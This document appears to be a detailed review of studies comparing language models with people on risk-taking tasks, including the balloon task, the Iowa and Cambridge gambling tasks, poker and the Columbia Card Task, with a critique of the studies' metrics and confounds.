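Critics have made a broader version of this point, which Xie and Zhu (2025) first tested in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. When they removed crucial information from the task instructions, Centaur still predicted people's choices much better than the cognitive models did. Both researchers later helped build MindGym.

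In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) took the four tasks on which Centaur fitted people best and made three altered versions of the text. One dropped the instructions and kept the description of what happened. Another kept only the keypresses. The third replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J, regardless of the surrounding text.

Centaur beat the cognitive models on all four tasks, both when the instructions were missing and when they were misleading. Given only the keypresses, it still beat them on two of the four. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial regularities in the data, such as whether a person's responses tend to repeat or alternate. However, Centaur's predictions were best with the original text on every task, so the missing information helped somewhat.

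The test with the letter J is weaker evidence against Centaur than it seems. Centaur was trained to predict what participants did, and the transcripts show that they did not press J every time. A good predictor should give more weight to hundreds of recorded keypresses than to one sentence that contradicts them. The results with only the keypresses are stronger evidence, because a model that still predicts well in that condition can't be using the meaning of the task.

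The same shortcut would work in the balloon task, which was not one of the four tasks. With everything but the keypresses removed, a balloon game is a long run of one key, a single press of another, and then another long run. The lengths of earlier runs would give a fair idea of when the next one will end. Bursts would make this prediction less accurate, because a burst balloon has no cash-out and its pumps would merge with those of the next balloon.

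A more informative experiment would delete only the announcements of bursts and test how well Centaur predicts play on the balloons that follow, where people tend to stop sooner. If Centaur predicted just as well without the announcements, its success would come from tracking habits and would be weak evidence of how people respond to losses.

### Base models and assistants

Chatbots are trained in two stages. The first produces a *base model*, which continues text. The second, *post-training*, turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions, reasons in steps or processes images. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) used replay to test how post-training affects a model's fit with human behaviour. They built a larger collection, Psych-201, with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses, and compared base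 models with their post-trained versions in the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families.

The study reports results by model and by broad domain, such as risky choice or reasoning, but not for the balloon task separately. Post-training made predictions of human responses worse in every domain. The average effect was small (a standardised difference of 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models), but it was larger in newer models. Among the instruction-following Qwen models, it rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5.

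A possible explanation is that assistants give more extreme probabilities, while people are inconsistent. Binz and colleagues (2026) therefore checked accuracy, which should not fall if the top-rated answer stays the same. Accuracy fell too, so overconfidence can't be the full explanation. This check would reveal almost nothing on the balloon task, because a model that always gives pumping a probability of 60 per cent has the same accuracy as one that always gives it 99 per cent.

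Adding an interview before each transcript, with facts such as the participant's age, nationality, education and questionnaire scores, barely changed the fit (between −0.02 and 0.02 in standardised terms). This result covers many tasks at once, so it doesn't rule out a benefit on the balloon task. But people's questionnaire scores are only weakly related to how much they pump, so a model can't infer much about pumping from them.

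### Letting the models play

For MindGym, Cao and colleagues turned 25 psychological tasks into text environments in which a model acts, receives the result and acts again. They tested three post-trained models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Flash. Each model was to play every task five times under each of five memory settings, which ranged from no record of earlier decisions to a full one. The models completed 1,812 of the 1,875 planned games, and most of the rest ended early at a screening step in a task about mood.

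The balloon task has 30 balloons and awards one point per pump. The burst points come from the human experiment, in random order. The model must answer each decision with only the number of an action, and an invalid answer ends the game. All three models ran without extended reasoning.

With three models and five memory settings, there were 15 combinations. None of them came close to human play.

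| Player | Pumps per balloon | Adjusted average pumps | Balloons that burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| People set aside for testing | 36.7 | 40.2 | 33.5% |
| Network trained on people | 37.4 | 39.7 | 34.0% |
| Language models, range over 15 combinations | 1.5 to 5.3 | 1.5 to 5.4 | 2.7% to 4.0% |

The first column includes pumps on balloons that burst. The network's row comes from games it played itself, with each choice drawn at random according to its probabilities. It matched people closely on all three measures, so a program can play like people when its own choices determine what happens next, at least if it was trained on human games.

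Cao and colleagues don't report earnings on the balloon task, but multiplying the adjusted average by the share of balloons that survived gives an estimate of about 27 points per balloon for people and between 1.5 and a little over 5 for the language models. By this estimate, even the boldest combination earned about a fifth as much as people did.

The most cautious combination averaged 1.5 pumps per balloon, not far from the roughly one pump expected from tossing a coin before every pump and cashing out on tails. The least cautious combination's average was roughly what you would get by rolling a die before each pump and cashing out on a six. These averages can't show whether a model stopped at random or at the same small number every time.

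The models avoided the all-or-nothing play that CogBench found in an earlier generation. They pumped at least once on most balloons and then banked their points. This may reflect real caution, but there are other possible explanations. The models could not write out any reasoning, and the results for Qwen3's thinking mode suggest that this matters on the task. A preference for the action number that means banking would also end balloons early. No people have played the text version, so part of the gap between models and people could come from replacing a growing balloon on a screen with words.

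Post-training is another suspect, since all three models are assistants. MindGym has no base models for comparison, so it can't test this.

### A score that rewards repetition

MindGym's main measure of human-likeness is more abstract than a pump count. Each time the language model chooses, the network trained on people gives a probability for that choice, based on everything that has happened in the model's own game. The score is the average logarithm of these probabilities:

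S = (1/T) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T],

where T is the number of decisions and p₁, for example, is the probability that the network gave to the model's first choice. Scores closer to zero mean that the network found the choices more probable. The advantage of this method is that it needs no person who has been in exactly the same situation. The network can score a game that no human ever played.

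The drawback is that a player who always makes the most common human choice gets a high score, whereas real people vary and each unusual choice lowers their score. Cao and colleagues demonstrate this with the N-back task, in which the player sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter a given number of steps earlier. Most letters don't match, so a player who always answers "no match" scores −0.249 despite performing at chance. The people in the test set scored worse, at −0.458.

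In the balloon task, a player who never cashes out would benefit from this scoring. The constant predictor from earlier assigns every pump a probability of 98.2 per cent, so this player scores ln 0.982, or about −0.018. A typical person scores only −0.089, because each decision to cash out is improbable, even though the person earns points while the other player bursts every balloon. The real network takes balloon size into account, so its numbers would differ, but on 17 of the 20 tasks where the researchers made this comparison, the best fixed response scored at least as well as people.

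The score is also rescaled in a way that can flatter timid players. On the rescaled version, which the paper calls *completeness*, 0 stands for choosing at random and 1 for the average person. The balloon results on this scale appear only in charts, but a rough calculation shows how it behaves. Suppose the network gives early pumps a probability close to 1, so that they cost almost nothing, while an early cash-out costs some large amount L. A player who pumps n times and then cashes out makes n + 1 decisions and loses L once, for an average of −L/(n + 1). Random choice gets −L/2, and people are close to zero. The completeness is then about

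1 − 2/(n + 1).

On this scale, a player who stops after three pumps would score halfway between random and human, and one who stops after nine would score 80 per cent of the way to human, although people make about 37 pumps. The network also uses the player's history, so after ten balloons that all ended at three pumps, it may well treat another early cash-out as normal for this player. That would raise the score further even though the player was still just as cautious.

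The researchers acknowledge this problem and add a second measure that doesn't reward repetition. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* compares the full set of probabilities behind the model's choice with the network's. It is zero only if the two agree, and a player who is more predictable than people scores worse. Computing it requires the model's probabilities, which were available for DeepSeek and Qwen but not for GPT.

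The two measures lead to different conclusions about memory. Averaged over 23 tasks, giving the models a record of earlier decisions raised completeness from 0.66 to 0.89. But for DeepSeek and Qwen, averaged over 20 tasks, more predictable choices accounted for 76 to 95 per cent of the gain in the underlying score under three of the four kinds of memory. The divergence from people changed much less, and it grew under the fourth kind. These averages combine the balloon task with memory tests, bargaining games and other tasks, so they don't show whether memory helped on the balloon task.

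### Memory and bursts

A model without memory can't learn from a burst because it has no record of it when the next balloon starts. If memory helps a model learn, the model should pump differently with memory than without it. Cao and colleagues report the average number of pumps in each setting as a range across the three models.

| Memory setting | What the model receives about earlier decisions | Pumps per balloon |
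|---|---|---|
| Stateless | Nothing | 2.4 to 3.6 |
| Cumulative | The full record | 1.5 to 4.3 |
| Window | The last six decisions | 1.9 to 5.3 |
| Retrieval | The six decisions whose situations most resemble the current one | 2.1 to 3.7 |
| Surprise | Summaries of past episodes, plus the current episode in full | 1.5 to 4.3 |

In the Surprise setting, the model predicts what will happen next, and a new episode starts whenever the prediction is unusually wrong. For example, a burst after a run of safe pumps could trigger a new episode.

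No setting brought any model near the human average of 37 pumps. The full record had opposite effects on different models. Without memory, every model averaged between 2.4 and 3.6 pumps. With the full record, one model averaged 1.5, at least 0.9 lower than it did without memory, and another averaged 4.3, at least 0.7 higher. With only five games per combination, some of these differences could be luck.

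The Window setting's six decisions are a short memory in this task because every pump counts as a decision. For a model that pumps three times and cashes out, they cover the current balloon and one or two before it, so a burst drops out of the record almost immediately. For a player that pumps as many times as people do, six decisions would cover only a small part of a single balloon.

The natural test of learning is to compare play on the balloons just before and just after a burst, with and without memory. The paper doesn't report this for the balloon task, and its games had too few bursts to provide much evidence. Five full games give 150 balloons for each combination. At a burst rate of 2.7 to 4.0 per cent, only four to six of those burst, or about one per game, compared with about ten per 30-balloon game for people.

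Those few bursts probably had little to do with how boldly the models played. If burst points were spread evenly from 1 to 128, a model averaging 1.5 pumps would burst fewer than two balloons in 150, yet no combination burst fewer than four. The burst points from the human experiment probably include one very low number, so almost any player would burst one balloon per game.

The change in pumping from early to late in the game comes closest to measuring learning. People added 1.7 pumps on average, while the language models ranged from 1.9 fewer to 1.3 more, depending on the combination. The paper does not break this down by memory setting.

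The language models had reason to pump more. A player who makes three pumps on each of 30 balloons and sees one burst has survived 89 of 90 pumps. In the learning model of Wallsten, Pleskac and Lejuez, someone who initially expects one burst in 50 pumps and aims for 30 pumps per balloon would aim for about 38 after such a game. But 90 pumps is very little experience, about as much as a person gets from two or three balloons. Timid play therefore slows learning even for a language model that makes full use of its memory.

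A better test would give the models feedback they could learn from. Researchers could set several burst points at two or three pumps, so that even models that pump only a few times would reach them, and compare the number of pumps on the next balloon with the number after a cash-out. They could also begin the game with a recorded human history in which some balloons burst at pump 20 and others survived to 50, then let the model continue. A model that went back to three pumps would not be using the record. If it continued at around 40, researchers could then vary the bursts in the history and see whether its pumping changed accordingly.

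### The same model in replay and in closed-loop play

Replay could easily miss the kind of timid play that MindGym found. The table shows how several imaginary models, each with its own fixed chance of cashing out before every pump, would do in each test. It assumes that people cash out on 1.78 per cent of their choices and that burst points are spread evenly from 1 to 128.

| Model's chance of cashing out each time | Accuracy in replay | Negative log-likelihood in replay | Pumps per balloon in closed-loop play |
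|---|---|---|---|
| 1.78% | 98.2% | 0.089 | 34 |
| 5% | 98.2% | 0.104 | 16 |
| 10% | 98.2% | 0.144 | 8.4 |
| 20% | 98.2% | 0.248 | 3.9 |
| 40% | 98.2% | 0.518 | 1.5 |

All five versions have the same accuracy because each gives another pump a higher probability than cashing out. Replay follows the person's recorded choices, so the balloon continues past every point where the model might have stopped. In its own game, the model has a 20 per cent chance of stopping at each pump, so it soon cashes out and never reaches pump 20, let alone 37. The negative log-likelihood does reveal the problem, though someone used to scores around 0.5 on other tasks might not be alarmed by 0.248.

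Real models also react to the text they are given, which widens the gap. A model that reads about a person pumping 40 times on each balloon may predict more pumps than it would ever make on its own. Cao and colleagues tested the effect of an imposed history by running DeepSeek and Qwen in both replay and closed-loop play, but on four other tasks. Their replay history came from the network trained on people. The language models disagreed with the imposed choice about half the time, so they were often continuing a history they would not have produced. The memory setting with the best score also differed between replay and closed-loop play in four of the eight cases. The balloon task would be a good candidate for the same comparison because the models' pumping is so far from the human record.

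There is only indirect evidence of how Centaur would play. Binz and colleagues had it generate its own choices in three experiments, which did not include the balloon task, and it produced human-like patterns. They also ran it on CogBench, where the model plays the balloon game. Centaur scored better than Llama in every experiment and was closer to people on all ten measures of behaviour. However, the balloon results appear only in a chart, and many models earn nothing on the task, so being closer to people than Llama is a modest achievement.

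Minitaur, a smaller version of Centaur, was one of the models that earned nothing in Hou's later test. Its training on human choices could explain this. Before almost any pump, people are far more likely to continue than to stop. A model that has learned this and always picks the most probable choice will never cash out, so it will burst every balloon. Minitaur's zero earnings fit this explanation but don't prove it.

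MindGym's network makes about 37 pumps per balloon when it picks its answers at random according to its probabilities. In replay, it was as accurate as always answering "pump", so pumping must be its top answer nearly everywhere. If it always took its top answer, it would burst almost every balloon and earn next to nothing, even with the same knowledge of how people play. CogBench set the temperature to zero, which makes models always take their top answer. Some of the models that never cashed out there might have looked far less reckless if CogBench had sampled their answers.

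## Iowa and Cambridge gambling tasks and poker: adjusting to risk and to losses

We can't separate a player's beliefs about how likely the balloon is to burst from their attitude to risk using the number of pumps alone. Other gambling games make this easier. In the Iowa Gambling Task, players aren't told the odds, so they have to learn from wins and losses which choices pay. In the Cambridge Gambling Task, players see the odds and choose how much to bet. In poker, the result also depends on opponents.

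Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, gave the Iowa and Cambridge gambling tasks to five models and to newly recruited students in Xi'an, China. They also used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, a non-gambling task in which players work out a sorting rule that keeps changing. A different group of 120 students played each task. The students were 19 years old on average and earned more money for higher scores.

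The models were GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all of which now have successors. Unlike the models in CogBench and MindGym, they wrote out their reasons before every choice. They often scored higher than the students, but they learned and bet differently.

### Four decks with hidden losses

Researchers at the University of Iowa introduced the Iowa gambling task in 1994 to study patients with damage to the front of the brain. The player repeatedly picks a card from one of four decks. Every card pays a reward, and some also carry a penalty. Decks A and B pay more per card than C and D, but their penalties outweigh the rewards in the long run, while C and D leave the player with a profit. *BioLLMAgent* (Zuo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version as 100 rounds in which half the cards in A and C carry a penalty, compared with a tenth in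 B and D.

Li and colleagues shortened the game to 80 rounds. They also turned the decks into treasure chests and changed the payoffs so that models would be less likely to recognise a famous experiment. Players started with a loan of 2,000 points. The researchers told them that some chests were worse than others, but that they could still win by avoiding the worst ones. Penalties came out of the player's total, so one bad choice could lose more points than the player had just won.

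| Player | Advantage over people, in standard deviations | Learning slope | Good decks, last 10 rounds | Deck C | Deck D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 0.37 | 62% | 32% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 1.14 | 0.47 | 71% | 27% | 44% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.46 | 0.93 | 97% | 9% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.97 | 1.03 | 97% | 40% | 57% |
| o4-mini | 2.44 | 0.77 | 96% | 80% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.50 | 0.88 | 97% | 58% | 39% |

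The advantage is the net score, the share of picks from good decks minus the share from bad ones. The slope is the average rise in the share of good picks per round, apparently in percentage points. Random picking would give 50 per cent good decks, so the students had learned only a little by the end. GPT-4o did slightly better. The other four models had almost stopped choosing bad decks and came close to two standard computer strategies for this kind of problem.

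The models had a large advantage, though. Before each choice, the prompt listed every earlier pick with its reward and penalty, so a model could compare the decks' totals. The students saw only the latest result and their running score, and had to remember the rest. The models may also have recognised the task from its four options with hidden penalties, despite the rewording. That would give them reason to distrust the big rewards, but the study did not test whether they recognised it.

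### How models and people learned from losses

To compare how the players learned, Li and colleagues fitted a formula from psychology to their choices. Each deck has a running value, E. After every round, the values of all four decks shrink to a fraction A of what they were, and the deck just chosen also gains the subjective value of its latest outcome, u:

new E = A × old E + u.

A gain of x points has the subjective value x^α, and a loss of x points has the value −λx^α. When α is near 1, a loss ten times larger counts nearly ten times as much, while a small α makes large and small amounts count about the same. When λ is above 1, losses count for more than equal gains. A fourth parameter, c, describes how reliably the player picks the deck with the highest value.

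| Player | A | Rounds until an outcome's weight halves | α | λ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.71 | 2 | 0.32 | 1.10 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.94 | 12 | 0.94 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.99 | 53 | 0.95 | 1.19 | 0.41 |
| o4-mini | 0.90 | 7 | 0.82 | 1.49 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.98 | 31 | 0.84 | 1.87 | 0.52 |

These are averages, and the third column is calculated from A. The formula implies that old outcomes fade quickly when A is low, so the students' choices depended mostly on the last few rounds. Li and colleagues, who call A a learning rate, describe the opposite, with people weighting old and recent outcomes more evenly than the models do. I would expect people without a written record to rely on recent rounds, and giving them one might remove much of the difference between them and the models.

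The evidence that models react more strongly to losses than people do is mixed. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini have clearly higher values of λ, the weight given to losses relative to gains, than people. Claude and Gemini are very close to the human average, and GPT-4o doesn't differ significantly from people. The human average is misleading, though, because a minority of students gave losses far more weight than gains. The median is only 0.59, so the typical student gave losses less weight than gains.

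The difference in α is larger and appears in every model. By these estimates, making a loss ten times larger makes it count about twice as much for people and seven to nine times as much for the models. A single huge penalty should therefore make a model avoid a deck more than it would a person. Li and colleagues don't report what players chose immediately after a penalty, which would test this directly.

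Decks C and D pay the same in the long run, but C has frequent small penalties and D has rare large ones. The students split almost evenly between them, while every model favoured one or the other. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o favoured D, and o4-mini and DeepSeek favoured C. Li and colleagues infer that models are more sensitive to how often penalties come, which is hard to accept because the models' preferences went in opposite directions.

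The fitted values of α also suggest the opposite. Five separate losses weigh about three times as much as one loss five times the size for people, but only 1.1 to 1.3 times as much for the models, so the frequency of losses should matter less to the models. The preferences may have a simpler cause. A player who has found one good deck gains nothing by switching to the other good deck, and a model that closely follows its past results will tend to stay with the first. The students' even split is a group average, so many of them could also have stuck to one deck each.

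Zuo and colleagues built a system to imitate human play on this task. It learns through a formula, fitted to human data, that updates the value of each deck after every round. A language model acting out a persona contributes only a fixed preference for some decks.

### Bets with known odds

In the Cambridge task, a coin lies under one of ten boxes, some red and some blue. The player sees how many boxes are of each colour, guesses the colour of the box hiding the coin and bets part of their points on the guess. The player wins the amount of the bet if the guess is correct and loses it otherwise. Li and colleagues used splits from 6:4 to 9:1 and allowed bets of 5, 25, 50, 75 or 95 per cent of the player's points. They divided the 64 rounds into eight phases of eight, and the player started each phase with 100 points. They told the player that the coin's position was random every time, so there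 was nothing to learn from earlier rounds.

All five models chose the more common colour almost every time. The students did so less reliably, especially when the ratio was 6:4. The bets differed much more than the colour choices.

| Player | Share of points bet | Total score compared with people, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| People | Low at 6:4 (around 25%), rising clearly as the odds improved | – |
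| o4-mini | Around 90% at all odds | 1.16 higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Around 90% at all odds | 1.04 higher |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 60% | 0.69 higher |
| GPT-4o | Generally below 50% | 0.10 higher (not significant) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Typically under 30%, more at the best odds | 0.48 lower |

People adjusted their bets to the risk, and the models mostly didn't. Yet the models that adjusted least and bet most had the highest scores. The arithmetic of the game explains why. If a player bets a fraction b on a colour with probability p, their points grow on average by a factor of

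1 + b(2p − 1).

The expected payoff rises with the bet, b, whenever the chance of winning, p, is above one half, so the largest possible bet is best on average, even at 6:4. Li and colleagues therefore treat betting 95 per cent every time as the ideal strategy. But a player who does this loses almost everything on each wrong guess, and should expect two wrong guesses in eight.

The next table shows how a phase that starts with 100 points would end under different strategies, assuming each of the eight splits appears once. The typical result is the geometric mean, which gives much less weight to rare jackpots.

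| Bet | Average points at the end | Typical points at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Always 25% | 254 | 215 |
| Always 50% | 577 | 285 |
| Always 75% | 1,203 | 180 |
| Always 95% | 2,059 | 14 |
| 25% at 6:4, 50% at 7:3 and 8:2, 75% at 9:1 | 687 | 364 |

A player who always bets 95 per cent ends about two thirds of phases with 14 points or fewer. The high average comes from the 9 per cent of phases in which every guess is right and the player finishes with around 20,900 points. In a session of eight phases, the chance of at least one such phase is better than even. Because the total score adds the phases together, it favours players who accept losing nearly all their points in most phases.

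Raising the bet with the odds gives the best typical result, and the students' bets moved in that direction, so their lower totals don't show that they handled risk worse. Li and colleagues note that failing to adjust bets is a sign of cognitive dysfunction in patients, although their ideal strategy doesn't adjust bets either. A flat bet of 90 per cent could be a calculated attempt to maximise the average or a failure to consider the odds. Researchers could check which it was by reading the reasons the models wrote down.

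In the formula fitted to this task, one parameter sets both how much a player exaggerates probabilities (treating likely events as even likelier than they are) and how often the player picks the more common colour. A model that always picks that colour therefore pushes the estimate towards its upper limit of 5, even if it doesn't exaggerate the odds. The models' averages range from 4.3 to 4.99, compared with 2.9 for people, but these high values may not mean that the models exaggerate probabilities.

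Another parameter, ρ, is the weight given to the points left after a lost bet, so a high value means caution. It averages 0.002 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.01 for o4-mini and 0.8 for Claude, but 419 for GPT-4o and 692 for Gemini. The students' average is 64 and their median is 6.4, so they differed greatly from one another. Because timid and bold gamblers offset each other in an average, the students can look moderate as a group even if few of them were.

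Li and colleagues also repeated the tasks with GPT-4o under 19 variations, ten times each. Some changed the temperature or the size of the payoffs, and others had the model play a person of a certain age or ethnicity, or a risk-taking or risk-averse character. GPT-4o still favoured deck D in the Iowa task, and its bets in the Cambridge task stayed fairly flat across the odds. The descriptions may still have affected how much it bet, because a risk-taking character could have raised all its bets equally and kept the same flat pattern.

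### Poker at a higher price

In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six newer models play no-limit Texas hold'em. No people took part in the study. In this form of poker, players combine two private cards with up to five shared cards that appear in stages. Two players make forced bets, the small and big blinds, before the others act. Each player then folds, matches the current bet or raises it by up to their whole stack of chips.

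The researchers measured *participation*, the share of hands in which a model voluntarily put chips in before the first shared cards appeared, and what they call *proactiveness*, the share in which it raised at that stage. Each table had six players with 1,000 chips each and blinds of 5 and 10. In the basic condition, copies of one model filled all six seats and played 30 sessions of 100 hands.

GPT-5.4 was the boldest, entering about 45 per cent of hands and raising in 21 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro entered only 18 to 23 per cent and raised in 6 to 15 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro fell in between. When the six models played one another, GPT-5.4 became bolder and Gemini, already the most cautious, became more cautious, while the other four hardly changed.

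At these mixed tables, GPT-5.4 won 31 per cent of hands and Gemini 8 per cent, where an equal share would be 17. A player who enters more hands wins more of them but also loses more. The study reports the average number of chips a model gained on winning hands but not the number it lost on the others, so these figures don't show whether bolder play gained chips overall.

Rong and colleagues then increased the big blind from 10 to 50, 100 and 200 while keeping the stacks at 1,000 chips. The table shows the average change in each measure from one blind level to the next, in percentage points.

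| Model | Participation | Raising before the shared cards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −4.8 | −3.1 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −4.7 | −2.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −3.9 | −2.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.3 | −3.7 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | −2.2 | −0.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.3 | −0.1 |

Claude pulled back most, entering hands about 14 percentage points less often at the highest blind than at the lowest. GPT-5.4 kept entering many hands but raised far less often, with its raise rate falling about 11 points from 21 per cent. Gemini's play barely changed, so its caution does not seem to have depended on the stakes, at least over this range.

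Rong and colleagues interpret the higher blinds as greater risk, but higher blinds also make folding more expensive. A player who folds every hand loses 15 chips per round of the table in the basic condition and 300 at the highest level, which is nearly a third of a full stack. The cost of entering a hand rises in proportion to the forced bets, from 10 chips for a chance at 15 to 200 for a chance at 300, so playing more cautiously is not clearly the sensible response. The slopes show which models reacted to the higher blinds, but not whether they reacted well.

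In another condition, one player started with a short stack of 500 or 100 chips while the others kept 1,000. MiMo entered far fewer hands, Claude and DeepSeek also pulled back clearly, and Qwen did so mildly. GPT-5.4 still entered many hands but raised less with the shortest stack, and Gemini again barely changed. Rong and colleagues conclude that most models became more cautious instead of taking desperate risks. However, a short stack also limits how much a bad hand can lose, since a player with 100 chips can lose at most 100.

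Neither condition shows how models react to losing. The prompt described only the current hand. The sample hands in the paper start from full stacks even late in a session, which suggests that the simulator refilled them each time. A short-stacked model was given fewer chips at the start of the hand rather than losing them in earlier ones.

### Does appetite for risk carry over between games?

Rong and colleagues found that models kept much the same style when their opponents changed, but all the games were poker. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, make the wider claim that a model's attitude to risk persists across quite different tasks. They tested six models and 100 people on three such tasks.

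In the first task, the player steers a drone across a grid with walls and hidden wind. In the second, hospital triage, the player watches a simulated patient's vital signs change and decides how urgently the patient needs treatment. In the third, the player sees recent prices of three assets and divides money among them.

The drone task is sequential, since each move affects the next. In the triage task, the player can wait for more information before deciding, but the analysis uses only the final urgency rating, not how long the player waited. In the investment task, the player makes one allocation per trial. Unlike the balloon task, none of these tasks lets the player build up winnings that one more step could wipe out.

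Sun and colleagues asked each player to rate the danger from 0 to 100, then compared this rating with the player's action, scored from 1 (cautious) to 5 (bold). This distinguishes players who see little danger from those who take the same action because they see the danger and accept it. The researchers fitted a statistical curve to estimate the expected action at every level of perceived danger and used the curve's average height as the measure of a model's risk attitude. Each model completed 100 trials per task.

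| Model | Rank in the drone task | Rank in both triage and investment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 | 4 |
| Qwen3 Max | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 6 |
| Grok 4 | 6 | 1 |

Rank 1 is the most cautious. Without Grok 4, the five remaining models rank in the same order on every task, so Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings, is 1.00, the maximum (p = 0.017). Grok 4 was the least cautious model in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. With all six models included, the drone ranking has a correlation of only 0.33 with each of the other rankings, and Kendall's W is 0.62 (p ≈ 0.10, by the same statistical approximation).

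Dropping the one model that disagrees is risky, but the agreement among the other five is still impressive. If the rankings were random, five of the six models would appear in the same order in all three tasks less than once in 2,000 attempts, even if the researchers could choose which model to leave out. The result supports a shared ordering of five models, but not a general rule that a model's attitude in one task predicts its attitude in another, because that rule failed as badly as it could for the sixth model.

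The measure of caution in the drone task may partly explain this result. It compares the number of up and down moves during wind, which it counts as careful correction, with the number of moves towards the goal. But the wind pushes the drone left and right, so moving up or down doesn't counteract it and may only show how the model steers around walls. The model also rates the danger after the flight, so the rating can't have guided its moves.

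Sun and colleagues found that the models' ranking by *risk sensitivity*, how strongly actions change with perceived danger, differed across tasks. They also found that the models covered a narrower range of risk attitudes than the people, which they attribute to training that steers models towards an average human preference. They didn't test that explanation, and six models would usually cover a narrower range than 100 people simply because there are fewer of them.

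The Cambridge and poker results provide a rough outside test, but the comparison has to be between companies because no model appears in more than one of the three studies.

| Company | Cambridge bets | Hands entered in poker | Order in triage and investment, without Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | High | Medium | Most cautious |
| DeepSeek | Very high | Low | Second |
| Google | Lowest | Lowest | Third |
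| Alibaba (Qwen) | – | Low | Fourth |
| OpenAI | Medium (GPT-4o), very high (o4-mini) | Highest | Boldest |

OpenAI's models were the boldest in both 2026 studies, but the rankings otherwise differed. Among models from the same five companies, Anthropic's was the most cautious in Sun and colleagues' tasks but the second boldest in poker. The correlation between the companies' ranking by poker participation and Sun and colleagues' order is between 0 and 0.2, depending on whether Qwen or DeepSeek comes second. DeepSeek's model made some of the largest bets in the Cambridge task, but later DeepSeek models were cautious in both other studies.

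The mismatches count against treating risk appetite as a company trait that persists from one version to the next. OpenAI's two models in the Cambridge task already differed greatly from each other. Because the mismatches are between different models, they can't refute the idea that each model has a stable attitude to risk. The two that bet around 90 per cent, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were the ones whose developers had trained them to reason at length before answering, so their large bets may reflect calculating average winnings more than a preference for risk.

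Models are no more consistent in how they adjust to risk. Gemini 1.5 Pro bet noticeably more at the best odds in the Cambridge task, but its successor did not adjust to the blinds in poker. GPT-4o barely changed its Cambridge bets with the odds, while GPT-5.4 raised much less often in poker as the blinds went up. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that sensitivity varies by task. People's scores on different risk tasks also correlate only weakly, and steering a model's internal activations towards risk transfers poorly between a card task and the balloon task.

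### Comparing these games with the balloon task

The Cambridge task states the odds in the prompt, so a model that bets the same share at 6:4 as at 9:1 can't be doing so because it misjudged hidden odds. The models nearly always backed the more common colour, so they used the odds to choose a colour even when they didn't use them to set the bet.

The Iowa task adds losses that reduce past winnings, and it gives players plenty of feedback. Players can't avoid the consequences of their choices, so a cautious start doesn't prevent learning. In MindGym's balloon task, by contrast, the language models stopped pumping so early that they saw only about one burst per game. This difference may partly explain why models look capable in the Iowa task but overly cautious with balloons.

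Poker is the hardest of these tasks to compare. A raise can win the pot immediately by making opponents fold, so raising with weak cards may be the best move as well as a bold one. How often a player enters hands also depends on how well it judges its cards. A model that enters 45 per cent of hands could be seeking risk, overrating its cards or exploiting copies of itself that fold too often.

Differences in the instructions complicate all these comparisons. DeepSeek-R1 bet around 90 per cent of its points when it could reason first and see the odds. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stopped after a few pumps in MindGym, where it could do neither. The model, the game and the opportunity to reason all changed at once, so these results don't show which change made the difference.

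The games would involve different kinds of risk even if the model and instructions were the same. The thirty-first pump on a standard balloon risks the money from 30 pumps to earn one more pump's worth, with a 1 in 98 chance of losing it. A Cambridge bet at 9:1 can win as much as it can lose, with a 1 in 10 chance of losing. A player put off mainly by the size of a possible loss would find the pump worse, while one put off mainly by its likelihood would find the bet worse. One player could therefore look bolder than the other in one game and more cautious in the other game, even though neither had changed its attitude to risk.

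## Self-control personas in the Columbia Card Task

Having the same model act out different personalities in the same game changes fewer things at once than comparing different companies' models, or comparing poker with a coin-guessing game. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Personality Illusion* with the Columbia Card Task, in which the player turns over cards for points until a loss card ends the round. They told models to be disciplined and focused, traits associated with lower risk-taking in people. The models then described themselves as more self-controlled but did not reliably turn over fewer cards.

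### The card game

The game deals 32 cards face down. Most are gain cards, which add points, and a few are loss cards, which subtract them. According to the players' instructions in Columbia University's *Columbia Card Task*, players are told how many cards of each kind there are and what they are worth, so only the cards' positions are unknown. UBC Sauder's *Columbia Card Task (CCT)* describes a version with one, two or three loss cards, in which a gain card adds 10, 20 or 30 points and a loss card subtracts 250, 500 or 750. Players keep the points from earlier in the round, but a loss card usually subtracts much more than they have earned.

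The Columbia Card Task has a "hot" version, in which the player turns over one card at a time, and a "cold" version, in which the player states in advance how many cards to turn over.

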